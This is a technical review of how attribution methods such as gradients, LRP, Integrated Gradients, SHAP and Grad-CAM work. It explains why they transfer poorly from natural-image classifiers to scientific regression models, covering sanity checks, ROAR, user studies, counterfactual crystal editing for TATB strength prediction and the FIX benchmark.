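# Explaining Deep Neural Networks in Science: Why Methods Built for Natural Images Transfer Poorly to Scientific Prediction Models

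## What explanation methods compute, and which models scientists apply them to

Explanation methods for neural networks show what a trained network's output depended on. Most give every input value a score, and if the input is an image, the scores form a heatmap that a reader can lay over it. Many of these methods became popular on natural images, which are photographs of everyday objects. Scientists now apply them to networks that predict the strength of a material, tomorrow's weather or the flow of a fluid.

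When a network labels a photograph "cat" and the heatmap marks the cat's head, anyone can see that this is a sensible place to look. *Explainable Deep Learning for Uncovering Actionable Scientific Insights for Materials Discovery* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) compares this with a network that uses an electron-microscope image of a powder to predict how strong the pressed material will be. The heatmap again marks some pixels, but a pixel corresponds to no concept in materials science, so a scientist cannot tell from the map whether the strength comes from the size of the crystals or from the pores between them.

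### The models

The cat network is a classifier, so it scores each category in a fixed list and picks the one with the highest score. The powder network does regression, meaning it predicts a continuous quantity. So do most scientific prediction models, which are neural networks that scientists train on measured or simulated data to predict a physical, chemical or biological quantity. The inputs and outputs of these models vary considerably.

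The powder model takes a micrograph of crystals of TATB, an explosive, and predicts the peak stress that the material bears after pressing. *Predicting Compressive Strength of Consolidated Molecular Solids* (2019), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, introduced models of this sort. They let researchers estimate strength without having to press a sample and crush it.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how a weather-forecasting network takes the present state of the atmosphere, returns a later state, and often receives its own output as the input for the next step. Each state is made up of fields, which are quantities with a value at every point in space, such as air temperature over Europe. When the network reuses its output, an early error can carry through the whole forecast and any explanation of it.

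Some field-to-field networks are neural operators, which learn a map from one function to another, such as from a fluid's initial state to its state some time later, and so accept the same field on different grids. An ordinary network maps one fixed-length list of numbers to another, and its predictions at different grid resolutions generally disagree, as *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) points out. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) treats the ability to accept different grids as the property that sets neural operators apart. *PIKFNO* (2026) also requires that the architecture be able, in theory, to approximate operators in general. The grid affects explanations too, because halving the spacing of a two-dimensional grid gives a neural operator four times as many inputs but nearly the same prediction. If the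 scores have to add up to the prediction, the average score per cell therefore falls to about a quarter.

Other models predict one quantity of interest from a short list of parameters. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) use a small network that predicts the compressive strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. This kind of model is the easiest to explain because every input has a name, such as cement, water or blast furnace slag.

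Training data often come from a simulator, a program that computes a system's behaviour from equations or rules. Fluid-dynamics codes solve equations, while agent-based models of traffic or epidemics simulate many individuals who each follow simple rules. A run can take too much computation to repeat thousands of times, so engineers train a surrogate model, a fast network that imitates the simulator. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, write the simulator as $y = f(x)$, where $x$ lists the design parameters and $y$ is the quantity of interest. The surrogate is an approximation $\hat f(x) \approx f(x)$ that the engineer fits to a limited set of runs. In the explanation literature, "surrogate" can also mean a simple, readable stand-in for a complicated model, but Palar and colleagues explicitly exclude that sense. A surrogate's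 input can also be a field instead of a short list of parameters, as in a neural operator that imitates a fluid solver.

### The methods, one formula each

In every formula below, the network is a function $f$ that turns input values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a single number. For a classifier, that number is the score of one class. Higgs and colleagues explain that users of a weather model have to choose the number, such as the value at one grid point or the mean over a region.

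**Gradient sensitivity.** The sensitivity of the output to an input is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the prediction changes when input $i$ changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew such maps for a classifier with 1,000 classes. They took the size of the derivative at each pixel, ignored its sign, and kept the largest value across the colour channels. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. The result describes a change in the prediction and leaves the prediction itself unexplained. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the difference in terms of a car detector: sensitivities show what would make the image more or less a car, which is a different matter from what makes it a car.

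The derivative can also be zero where an input mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$.

**Input×Gradient.** The remaining methods compute attributions or something close to them. An attribution divides a prediction, or its difference from the prediction for some reference input $x'$, among the inputs. The simplest one multiplies each derivative by the input's value:

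$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient-times-input scores each input by multiplying its value by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that input. In a linear model, this score is exactly what input $i$ contributes, its weight times its value. In other models, the scores may not add up to the prediction. For example, a load is pressure times area, which has the form $f = x_1 x_2$. At the point $(1, 1)$, each input receives a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 while the prediction is 1.

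**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and hand the prediction back through the network one layer at a time. If neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$, the neuron $i$ that feeds it receives the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k ,$$

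where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. Each neuron thus gets back relevance in proportion to what it put in. If two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to a neuron that holds a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. The shares always add up to what was there before, and this is the conservation rule:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} .$$

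Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output score back to its inputs, layer by layer, while keeping the total unchanged. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which divides at each junction of a circuit without any being lost. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this constraint without fixing an algorithm, so the name covers a family of rules. Some of these rules pass back only positive contributions. In a network with no constant terms and with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, the basic rule gives the same scores as Input×Gradient.

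**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat-function problem by collecting the gradient along the whole straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Each input's score is its average derivative along the line, times the distance the input moved. In the flat-function example, with reference 0, the derivative is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the average is $\tfrac12$ and the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the average derivative.

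**Shapley values (SHAP).** In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to split the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are available, minus the prediction when none are. The score is the average change in the prediction when input $i$ is added, over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, once the meaning of a missing input is fixed, no other additive scores satisfy three reasonable conditions. The main two are that the scores sum to the prediction, $v(N)$, and that an input's score never falls when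 a change to the model raises its contribution. Their software, SHAP, approximates the scores, because exact computation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ inputs and becomes impractical beyond about 20. A network normally cannot run with inputs missing, so the user must choose what replaces them, and this choice determines $v(S)$.

**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, score regions of a layer deep inside the network. They use the last convolutional layer, which still keeps the spatial layout of the image and consists of a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each responding to some pattern. With $y$ the score of the class and $Z$ the number of positions in a map,

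$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

The method weights each feature map by how strongly the class score responds to it on average, and the ReLU removes evidence against the class. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks the paper describes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map highlights whichever animal the user selects as the class.

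These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2$. With an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each input ½, but moving the reference to $(1, 0)$ makes Integrated Gradients credit $x_2$ with everything. The two methods can also differ when the reference is the same. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 3)$ with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole prediction to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude that every such method involves a choice about the reference, the path, the meaning of a missing input or the conservation rule, and that authors should report this choice with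 the heatmap.

### One prediction or the whole model

All of these formulas explain a single prediction, so their explanations are called local. For the concrete network, Samek and colleagues take a sample with low predicted strength and find that little cement and a low age lower the prediction, while plenty of blast furnace slag partly offsets this. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. One global method searches for the input that gives the largest output, $x^\star = \arg\max_x f(x)$. Here that is the concrete with the highest predicted strength, which does little to explain the prediction for a particular sample. Many researchers average local scores over many predictions, but the average can hide a lot, especially if they take absolute values first.

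The methods are also post-hoc, which means that the user applies them to a network after training. The alternative is to choose a model that people can read directly, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree. Samek and colleagues note that scientists long preferred linear models for this reason, even though these were often less accurate. A post-hoc method lets scientists keep the most accurate network they have, but the explanation is separate from the network and may be wrong.

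### How the methods reached the sciences

Explanation methods have moved from science to photographs as well as from photographs to science. According to Montavon and colleagues, researchers regularly used sensitivity analysis in medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and the prediction of which chemicals cause mutations before they applied it to image classifiers. Integrated Gradients matches a rule that economists had already devised for sharing costs. Photographs provided convenient defaults: pixels that viewers group into objects by eye, a class score, and a black image as the natural reference. A reference is much harder to choose for a weather map.

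In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) surveyed the use of explainable machine learning across the natural sciences. In their view, a collection of heatmaps or scores becomes an explanation only when someone adds knowledge of the field and a definite aim, so an algorithm usually cannot produce an explanation alone.

### Checking the model and learning about the system

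Scientists want explanations for two purposes. One is to check whether the model predicts from relevant information or from accidents of the dataset. Samek and colleagues mention diagnostic networks that pick up artefacts unrelated to the disease in tissue images. The other is to learn about the system that the model predicts, such as which feature of a powder makes it strong, or what in today's atmosphere leads to a storm on Thursday. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, follow the philosopher Emily Sullivan in calling these understanding *of* the model and understanding *with* the model.

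A surprising heatmap is much more useful for checking a network than for making discoveries. If the network relies on something irrelevant, the person checking it has found a fault they can fix. A scientist hoping for a discovery still has to work out whether the unexpected input reflects new science or a fault in the network.

Reliability is how well a model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model computes. Oh and Jin present a chain in which the model approximates the phenomenon and the explanation approximates the model, with reliability belonging to the first link and faithfulness to the second. Crushing new batches of powder tests the strength model's reliability but not the heatmap's faithfulness. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can agree with everything a scientist expects and still misdescribe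 how the network reached its prediction.

Faithfulness is much harder to measure than reliability, because reliability can be checked against outcomes, whereas nobody can look up the network's true reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that researchers rely on proxies, that these rest on different assumptions, and that the verdicts vary with the task and the model. A common proxy for images is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the prediction drops. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the drop could come from the image's strangeness. They found no empirical test that could distinguish such artefacts from faults in the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness.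 Methods that satisfy the same axiom can still disagree, as in the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, where both methods satisfy completeness but divide the credit differently.

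## How well the methods explain natural-image classifiers

Researchers first tested the faithfulness of heatmaps on natural images, where a model's predictions are easier to explain than on weather maps or micrographs.

### What a photograph supplies

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph form objects that people can name. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that labels a scene "bedroom" and a heatmap with high scores on the bed. The method scores only pixels, and the viewer recognises the bed. Samek and colleagues point out that such explanations assume the recipient can make sense of the input features. This assumption does not fully hold even for their model of concrete, because most people know what cement is but few know what a superplasticizer does.

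A black image, the natural reference input for photographs, shows nothing and resembles no class, but it is only nearly neutral. With this reference, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, even one that belongs to a black cat the network recognised, because the pixel matches the reference.

A classifier scores every class on a fixed list, so users can also ask why it chose one class over another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes tests for heatmaps used to answer such questions, for example "Why sports car and not convertible?"

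It is also easy to hide part of a photograph. Occlusion analysis covers one patch at a time and scores it by how much the prediction drops, $R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without patch } i)$. A car partly covered by a grey square still looks like a car with something in front of it. However, Samek and colleagues note that the square can create artefacts, and that some researchers fill the gap with a generative model instead.

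Finally, a viewer of a natural image already knows what it shows, and so can see at once whether a heatmap lies on the object that the network named. Many studies still judge heatmaps by eye in this way, according to the survey *xAI-CV* (2025). But a map can match the viewer's expectations without depending on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model, and found them strikingly similar. An edge detector marks a bird's outline, for example, and a viewer who expects the network to use the bird would take that outline as confirmation. If the network had actually relied on the branch behind the bird, the viewer would miss the fault.

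### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues therefore devised a test that does not depend on how the map looks. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers should change a heatmap that explains the network. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output layer to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

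The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same map throughout, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, did too.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird stayed visible for several more steps. Both methods multiply by the input image, so its outline can remain even when the gradient is random. In a linear model with random weights, for example, the gradient is white noise, so Input×Gradient is a noisy copy of the photograph.

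In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit clearly enough that the researchers thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate ones.

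*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the sanity checks depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both lead to a map of that object, since there is nothing else to mark. When the study used pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label, both the gradient and Guided Backprop passed. The original failure of Guided Backprop is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it first seemed. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

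Researchers still run the randomisation check and still find failures. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that diagnoses crop diseases from photographs of leaves, using 40 images of apple leaves. One of the methods tested was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image because a deep network's gradient can change erratically between nearly identical images. When the final classifier layer was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after the next block was also randomised, and it fell to 0.32 or below only when earlier layers were randomised too. SmoothGrad also pointed at the diseased spots more often, so a comparison by eye would have favoured the method that depended less on what the classifier had learned.

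### Removing pixels and retraining

Weight randomisation can show that a map does not depend on the network's weights, but not that the highlighted pixels matter. Altering those pixels does not settle the question either, since Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the strangeness of the altered image may cause the drop in the network's score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every training and test image with the average colour and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so the replaced pixels are no longer unfamiliar. If the new network is still less accurate than the original, the missing pixels probably held information that the remaining ones lack.

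The experiments used ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs, with five networks trained for every combination of method and removal rate. The control condition, which removed pixels at random, showed why retraining was needed. With 90% of the pixels removed, a network that had not been retrained fell from 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.5%, while a retrained one still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on.

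The table gives retrained accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed. A better ranking should produce a lower number.

| Ranking used to select the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from the gradient | 10.41% |

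By this measure, three popular methods did worse than a random choice of pixels. The two clear successes, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, start from gradients on noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. They may do better partly because both ignore the sign of the gradient. Squaring the three basic scores, without any averaging, raised them slightly above random. ROAR also has a known limitation. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

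A more serious problem is that the test appears to favor smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated it on small photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop caused no drop in accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while Grad-CAM did much better. The paper suggested that smooth maps might have an advantage, and blurring the map from its own method did improve the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) examined this directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a new version of which appeared at a 2026 workshop. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the network, because the blur has access only to the map. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each score with the largest one nearby improved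 it in 74.

They also give a two-pixel example of how this can happen. Suppose the label always equals the first pixel, and a heatmap correctly marks the pixel each model relies on. If a model relies on the second pixel, removing that pixel leaves accuracy high because a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel higher contains no information about any model, but ROAR gives it a better score because the label can't be predicted without the first pixel.

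In real photographs, the shape of the removed area affects how much accuracy drops. On bird pictures, a retrained network kept 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% when a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' lead may come from the shape of what they remove.

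### Whether heatmaps help people

Another way to test heatmaps is to ask whether people can use them to predict what the network will do. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an early experiment in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether a network had relied more on an image or on its caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

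*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled study with 64 people. Participants saw 12 example photographs with the network's results, then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Half of them also saw LRP heatmaps for the examples. They predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% without heatmaps, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.045). Across all groups, people predicted well when the network was right (79.4%) and worse than chance when it missed an animal (36.7%) or reported one that was not there (46.9%). The study was not designed to compare these cases, but the pattern suggests that people expected the network to succeed where they would have. Heatmaps also led participants to pay more attention to legs and outlines and less to properties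 such as contrast or lighting, which can affect the result but have no location to highlight.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to compare six methods on three tasks. Participants studied a few images with the network's answers and a heatmap, then predicted its answers on new images without a heatmap. In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy in the final session from 62.9% to 84.1%. On a task with two families of leaves that are hard to tell apart, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped less. On ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified, no method helped.

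They found no sign that the more faithful methods, as measured by deleting high-scoring pixels, were more useful to people. Usefulness seemed to depend on how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap shows where to look, which is enough if the network was responding to snow. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still has to work out whether the network responded to the ear's shape, colour or size.

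One difficulty with all these studies is that people can often do the task from the picture, without the heatmap. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which participants often succeeded even though the heatmaps were badly placed. To prevent this, Baer, Zhang and colleagues gave 200 people artificial time series instead of photographs. A peak or valley hidden among random bumps of similar size determined each curve's class, and a heatmap showed where to look. Because the researchers set this rule themselves, they could control exactly how much of the highlighted region was correct. Participants then predicted the class of new curves, still with heatmaps.

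Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps, where guessing would give 50%. It was 62.5% when 85% of the highlighted region was correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The evidence for a drop between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Correctness therefore mattered, but a moderately wrong heatmap was nearly as useless as a very wrong one. Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people, and only 14 of the 51 who saw them could describe the actual rule afterwards.

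Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, because someone who cannot tell that a heatmap is wrong may still rate it highly. One such study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), asked 65 graduate students whether heatmaps were sufficient and whether they trusted the classification.

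### What changes with scientific data

Some of the problems these methods have with photographs also arise with scientific data, where they can be worse. Input×Gradient can copy a sharp front in a temperature field just as it copies the outline of a bird, and a forecaster who expects the front to matter could take this as evidence that the model uses it. Greying out pixels already disrupts an image classifier, and blanking out a region of a flow field may also break the physical laws that link neighbouring values. A black image is a slightly biased reference for a photograph, but a temperature field of zeros represents a world at freezing point in Celsius or at absolute zero in kelvin.

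In other respects, scientific prediction differs in kind from classifying photographs. A network that predicts a material's strength has no rival class, so asking why it predicted one strength rather than another has no meaning until the user chooses the other strength. A micrograph may contain no region that corresponds to a single named thing. Most importantly, a scientist who hopes to learn something new from a model does not know the answer in advance. On photographs, knowing the answer made poor heatmaps look convincing, but it also let people reach the right answer despite them. A scientist without that knowledge is more like the people reading Baer and colleagues' curves, who had only the heatmap to guide them and could not tell whether it was right.

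## When single pixels mean nothing to the scientist

A reader can understand an attribution only as well as they understand the units that receive the scores. In the concrete model, the units were cement, water and slag, so the scores were easy to understand. In the Livermore micrographs of TATB powder, each unit is a pixel covering about a thousandth of a millimetre of crystal surface.

Adding up the heatmap values of neighbouring pixels does not always help, because some of what a scientist wants to know is not located at any particular place in the image. Average crystal size is a property of the whole image, so no heatmap can show that the powder would be stronger if its crystals were smaller. Physical fields have the same problem on a larger scale. A simulated flow between two plates can have 3.7 million grid points with three velocity components at each, while turbulence researchers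 think in terms of streaks, vortices and bursts of fluid leaving the wall.

### Editing the crystals

Liu and colleagues wanted to explain their strength model in terms of crystals. They scanned 30 batches of TATB with an electron microscope and cut the scans into tiles about a quarter of a millimetre wide. This gave 69,894 images, of which 59,690 were usable. To measure strength, they pressed powder from each batch into cylinders an inch high, compressed these and recorded the peak stress. They labelled every tile with its batch's peak stress and trained a convolutional network to predict the label from a single tile. Its average error was about 3%.

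Materials scientists also looked through many images of each batch and estimated four attributes by eye, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- size, the average size of the crystals
- porosity, how many pinprick holes the crystals have
- polydispersity, how much the crystals vary in size
- facetness, whether the crystals have flat faces that meet at angles or smooth, rounded edges

That made only 30 values per attribute for nearly 60,000 images. The team first tried to train a network to generate micrographs from scratch and failed, probably because they had too few images and labels. They then turned to attGAN, an image-editing network designed for photographs of faces. It takes a picture and a list of attributes and returns the picture with those attributes changed, such as the same face with different hair. Trained on the micrographs, it returned the same patch of powder with smaller crystals or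 more holes. Three materials scientists struggled to tell the edited images from real ones and agreed that the edits showed the intended changes. Facetness was the exception, because editing it also changed the size of the crystals and how much they varied.

This kind of explanation is called counterfactual because it shows what the input would look like if something were different, and what the network would then predict. Some earlier methods did this for photographs by replacing patches of the image, which limits the changes they can make. The explanation is also concept-based, meaning that it describes the network through concepts that people supply. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) use this name in *Actionable Attribution Maps for Scientific Machine Learning*, a shorter version of the study. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which reported the experiment with images and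 captions, had already introduced a concept-based method for photographs. That method collects examples of a concept such as stripes, finds the direction in a layer's activity that separates them from random images, and measures how a class score changes along that direction. The Livermore method changes the input instead, so a scientist can look at the result.

The team used the editor in two ways. In the forward mode, they fixed three attributes, varied the fourth and recorded the predictions. For one tile, they made 11 versions with the size attribute running from 0 to 1, and the predicted strength fell as crystal size increased. They then compared batches of high, medium and low strength. In all three, larger crystals lowered the prediction and better-faceted crystals raised it, while the effects of porosity and polydispersity varied by batch.

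Changing one attribute at a time does not show how attributes combine. In the backward mode, the scientist therefore names a target strength $p$, and an optimiser looks for the smallest change in the attributes that reaches it:

$$\min_{A'} \; \lambda \,\lVert p - R(G(I; A')) \rVert_2 + \lVert A - A' \rVert_1 .$$

Here $I$ is the tile, $A$ its present attributes, $G$ the editor and $R$ the strength model. The first term pulls the prediction towards the target. The second adds up the changes in the attributes and favours changing only a few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. For the weak batch, the optimiser raised the predicted strength by shrinking the crystals and increasing the other three attributes. Averaged over whole batches, shrinking the crystals appeared to be the most effective way to raise the prediction.

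### What the strength model may have learned

The 3% error is less impressive than it sounds, because the 59,690 images have at most 30 different labels. The team tested the model on a held-out 10% of the images, but these came from the same 30 batches as the training images. A network could do well on this test by recognising which batch an image came from and returning that batch's strength. It could recognise the batch by any peculiarity, possibly even a difference in how the microscope recorded it. Holding out whole batches would test whether the network does this. Liu and colleagues write that the model would be valuable for screening new powders if it is accurate on unseen batches, but they report no test on one.

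This affects the explanation as well as the model. If the network does recognise batches, an edit that shrinks the crystals makes a tile look more like one from a fine-grained batch, and the prediction moves towards that batch's strength. If the fine-grained batches happen to be the stronger ones, the curve slopes downwards just as it did in the study. The curve would correctly describe the network, but it would rest on a correlation across 30 powders, because only the images were edited and not the powders themselves.

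The editor has a similar weakness. It learned what "size" looks like from 30 batch-level estimates, so its size edits may also change anything else that differs between coarse and fine batches. Experts can catch these extra changes only if they are visible. Liu and colleagues found that passing a tile through the editor can shift the prediction slightly even when a person notices no difference between the original and the reconstruction. The network therefore responds to details that the experts who approved the images could not check.

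The study's main result agrees with practice. Specialists told the team that they often grind TATB when a sample is too weak, and that grinding makes the crystals smaller and more varied in size. This agreement is some reassurance that the model is sensible, but it also means that the specialists already knew the study's clearest finding.

### Grouping pixels into features that experts recognise

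The Livermore method needs experts to rate every batch. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, tested whether programs can find meaningful units without such help. They call a unit an expert feature if it groups related input values and matches something that specialists reason about. The benchmark has six datasets:

- maps of cosmic matter
- simulated telescope observations of supernovae and other changing objects
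- chest X-rays
- images from gallbladder surgery
- conversations rated for politeness
- Reddit comments labelled by emotion

A grouping method receives one input with $d$ values and returns a set of groups. A function called ExpertAlign rates each group from 0 to 1. Each input value then receives the average rating of the groups that contain it, or zero if it is in none, and the FIXScore is the average over all input values:

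$$\mathrm{FIXScore} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_d}{d}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\text{sum of the ratings of the groups containing } i}{\text{number of groups containing } i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of value $i$. For the surgery images, ExpertAlign compares a group with organs that surgeons outlined. It divides the number of pixels that the two share by the number that either contains, and keeps the best match. For the X-rays it does the same with anatomical outlines, although these come from a pretrained segmentation model because no dataset had both outlines and diagnoses.

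Suppose an image has six pixels, where pixels 1 to 3 are one organ and pixels 4 to 6 are another. A method produces the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}. The first group matches an organ exactly, so it scores 1. The second shares one pixel with each organ, out of four pixels in the group and organ combined, so it scores ¼. Pixels 1 and 2 score 1, pixel 3 scores the average of 1 and ¼, pixel 4 scores ¼, and pixels 5 and 6 score 0 because no group contains them. The FIXScore is the average over all six pixels, 2.875 / 6, or about 0.48.

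The table shows average scores on the three image datasets. Quickshift merges similar neighbouring pixels, watershed treats brightness as height and floods the resulting landscape, Segment Anything is a large pretrained segmentation model, and CRAFT extracts concepts from a network's internal activity. The clustering method merges Quickshift segments that have similar features in a pretrained image network.

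| Grouping | Surgery | Chest X-ray | Cosmic matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Random pixels | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Quickshift | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Watershed | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Segment Anything | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| CRAFT | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Clustered segments | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. This fairly describes the X-ray column, but the other two columns also show problems with the score. On the surgery images, the best result, 0.46, came from treating the whole image as one feature, which explains nothing. With a single group, the formula reduces to the share of the image that the largest annotated region covers, so the result depends more on the images than on the method.

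The cosmic matter column is the most relevant to science and the least informative. Each map is a simulated image of 66 by 66 pixels, from which the model estimates the amount of matter in the universe ($\Omega_m$) and how unevenly it is spread ($\sigma_8$). Cosmologists reason about voids, which are large regions with little matter, and clusters, which are small dense spots. The benchmark counts a pixel as void if its value is below zero and as cluster if it is more than three standard deviations above zero. ExpertAlign is the share of a group's pixels that are void or cluster, multiplied by a purity factor that is lower when the group mixes the two. Jin and colleagues write that purity is 0 for an even mix, but their formula gives ½, so mixing can lower a group's score by at most half.

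This explains why random pixels do as well as Segment Anything. If a group of $n$ pixels contains $m$ void or cluster pixels, each of its $n$ pixels receives purity × $m/n$, so together they contribute purity × $m$ and the group's size cancels out. When the groups cover the map without overlapping, the score is therefore the fraction of the map that is void or cluster, minus a deduction for groups that mix the two. The deduction is usually small because few pixels are bright enough to count as clusters. A handful of dark pixels scattered across the map scores as highly as a real void because the formula does not require the pixels to be adjacent.

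The methods' scores differ more on the supernova data. The expert features in these data are stretches of time in which an object's brightness at one wavelength rises or falls linearly. Cutting the series into equal slices scored between 0.03 and 0.06, while clustering scored 0.26.

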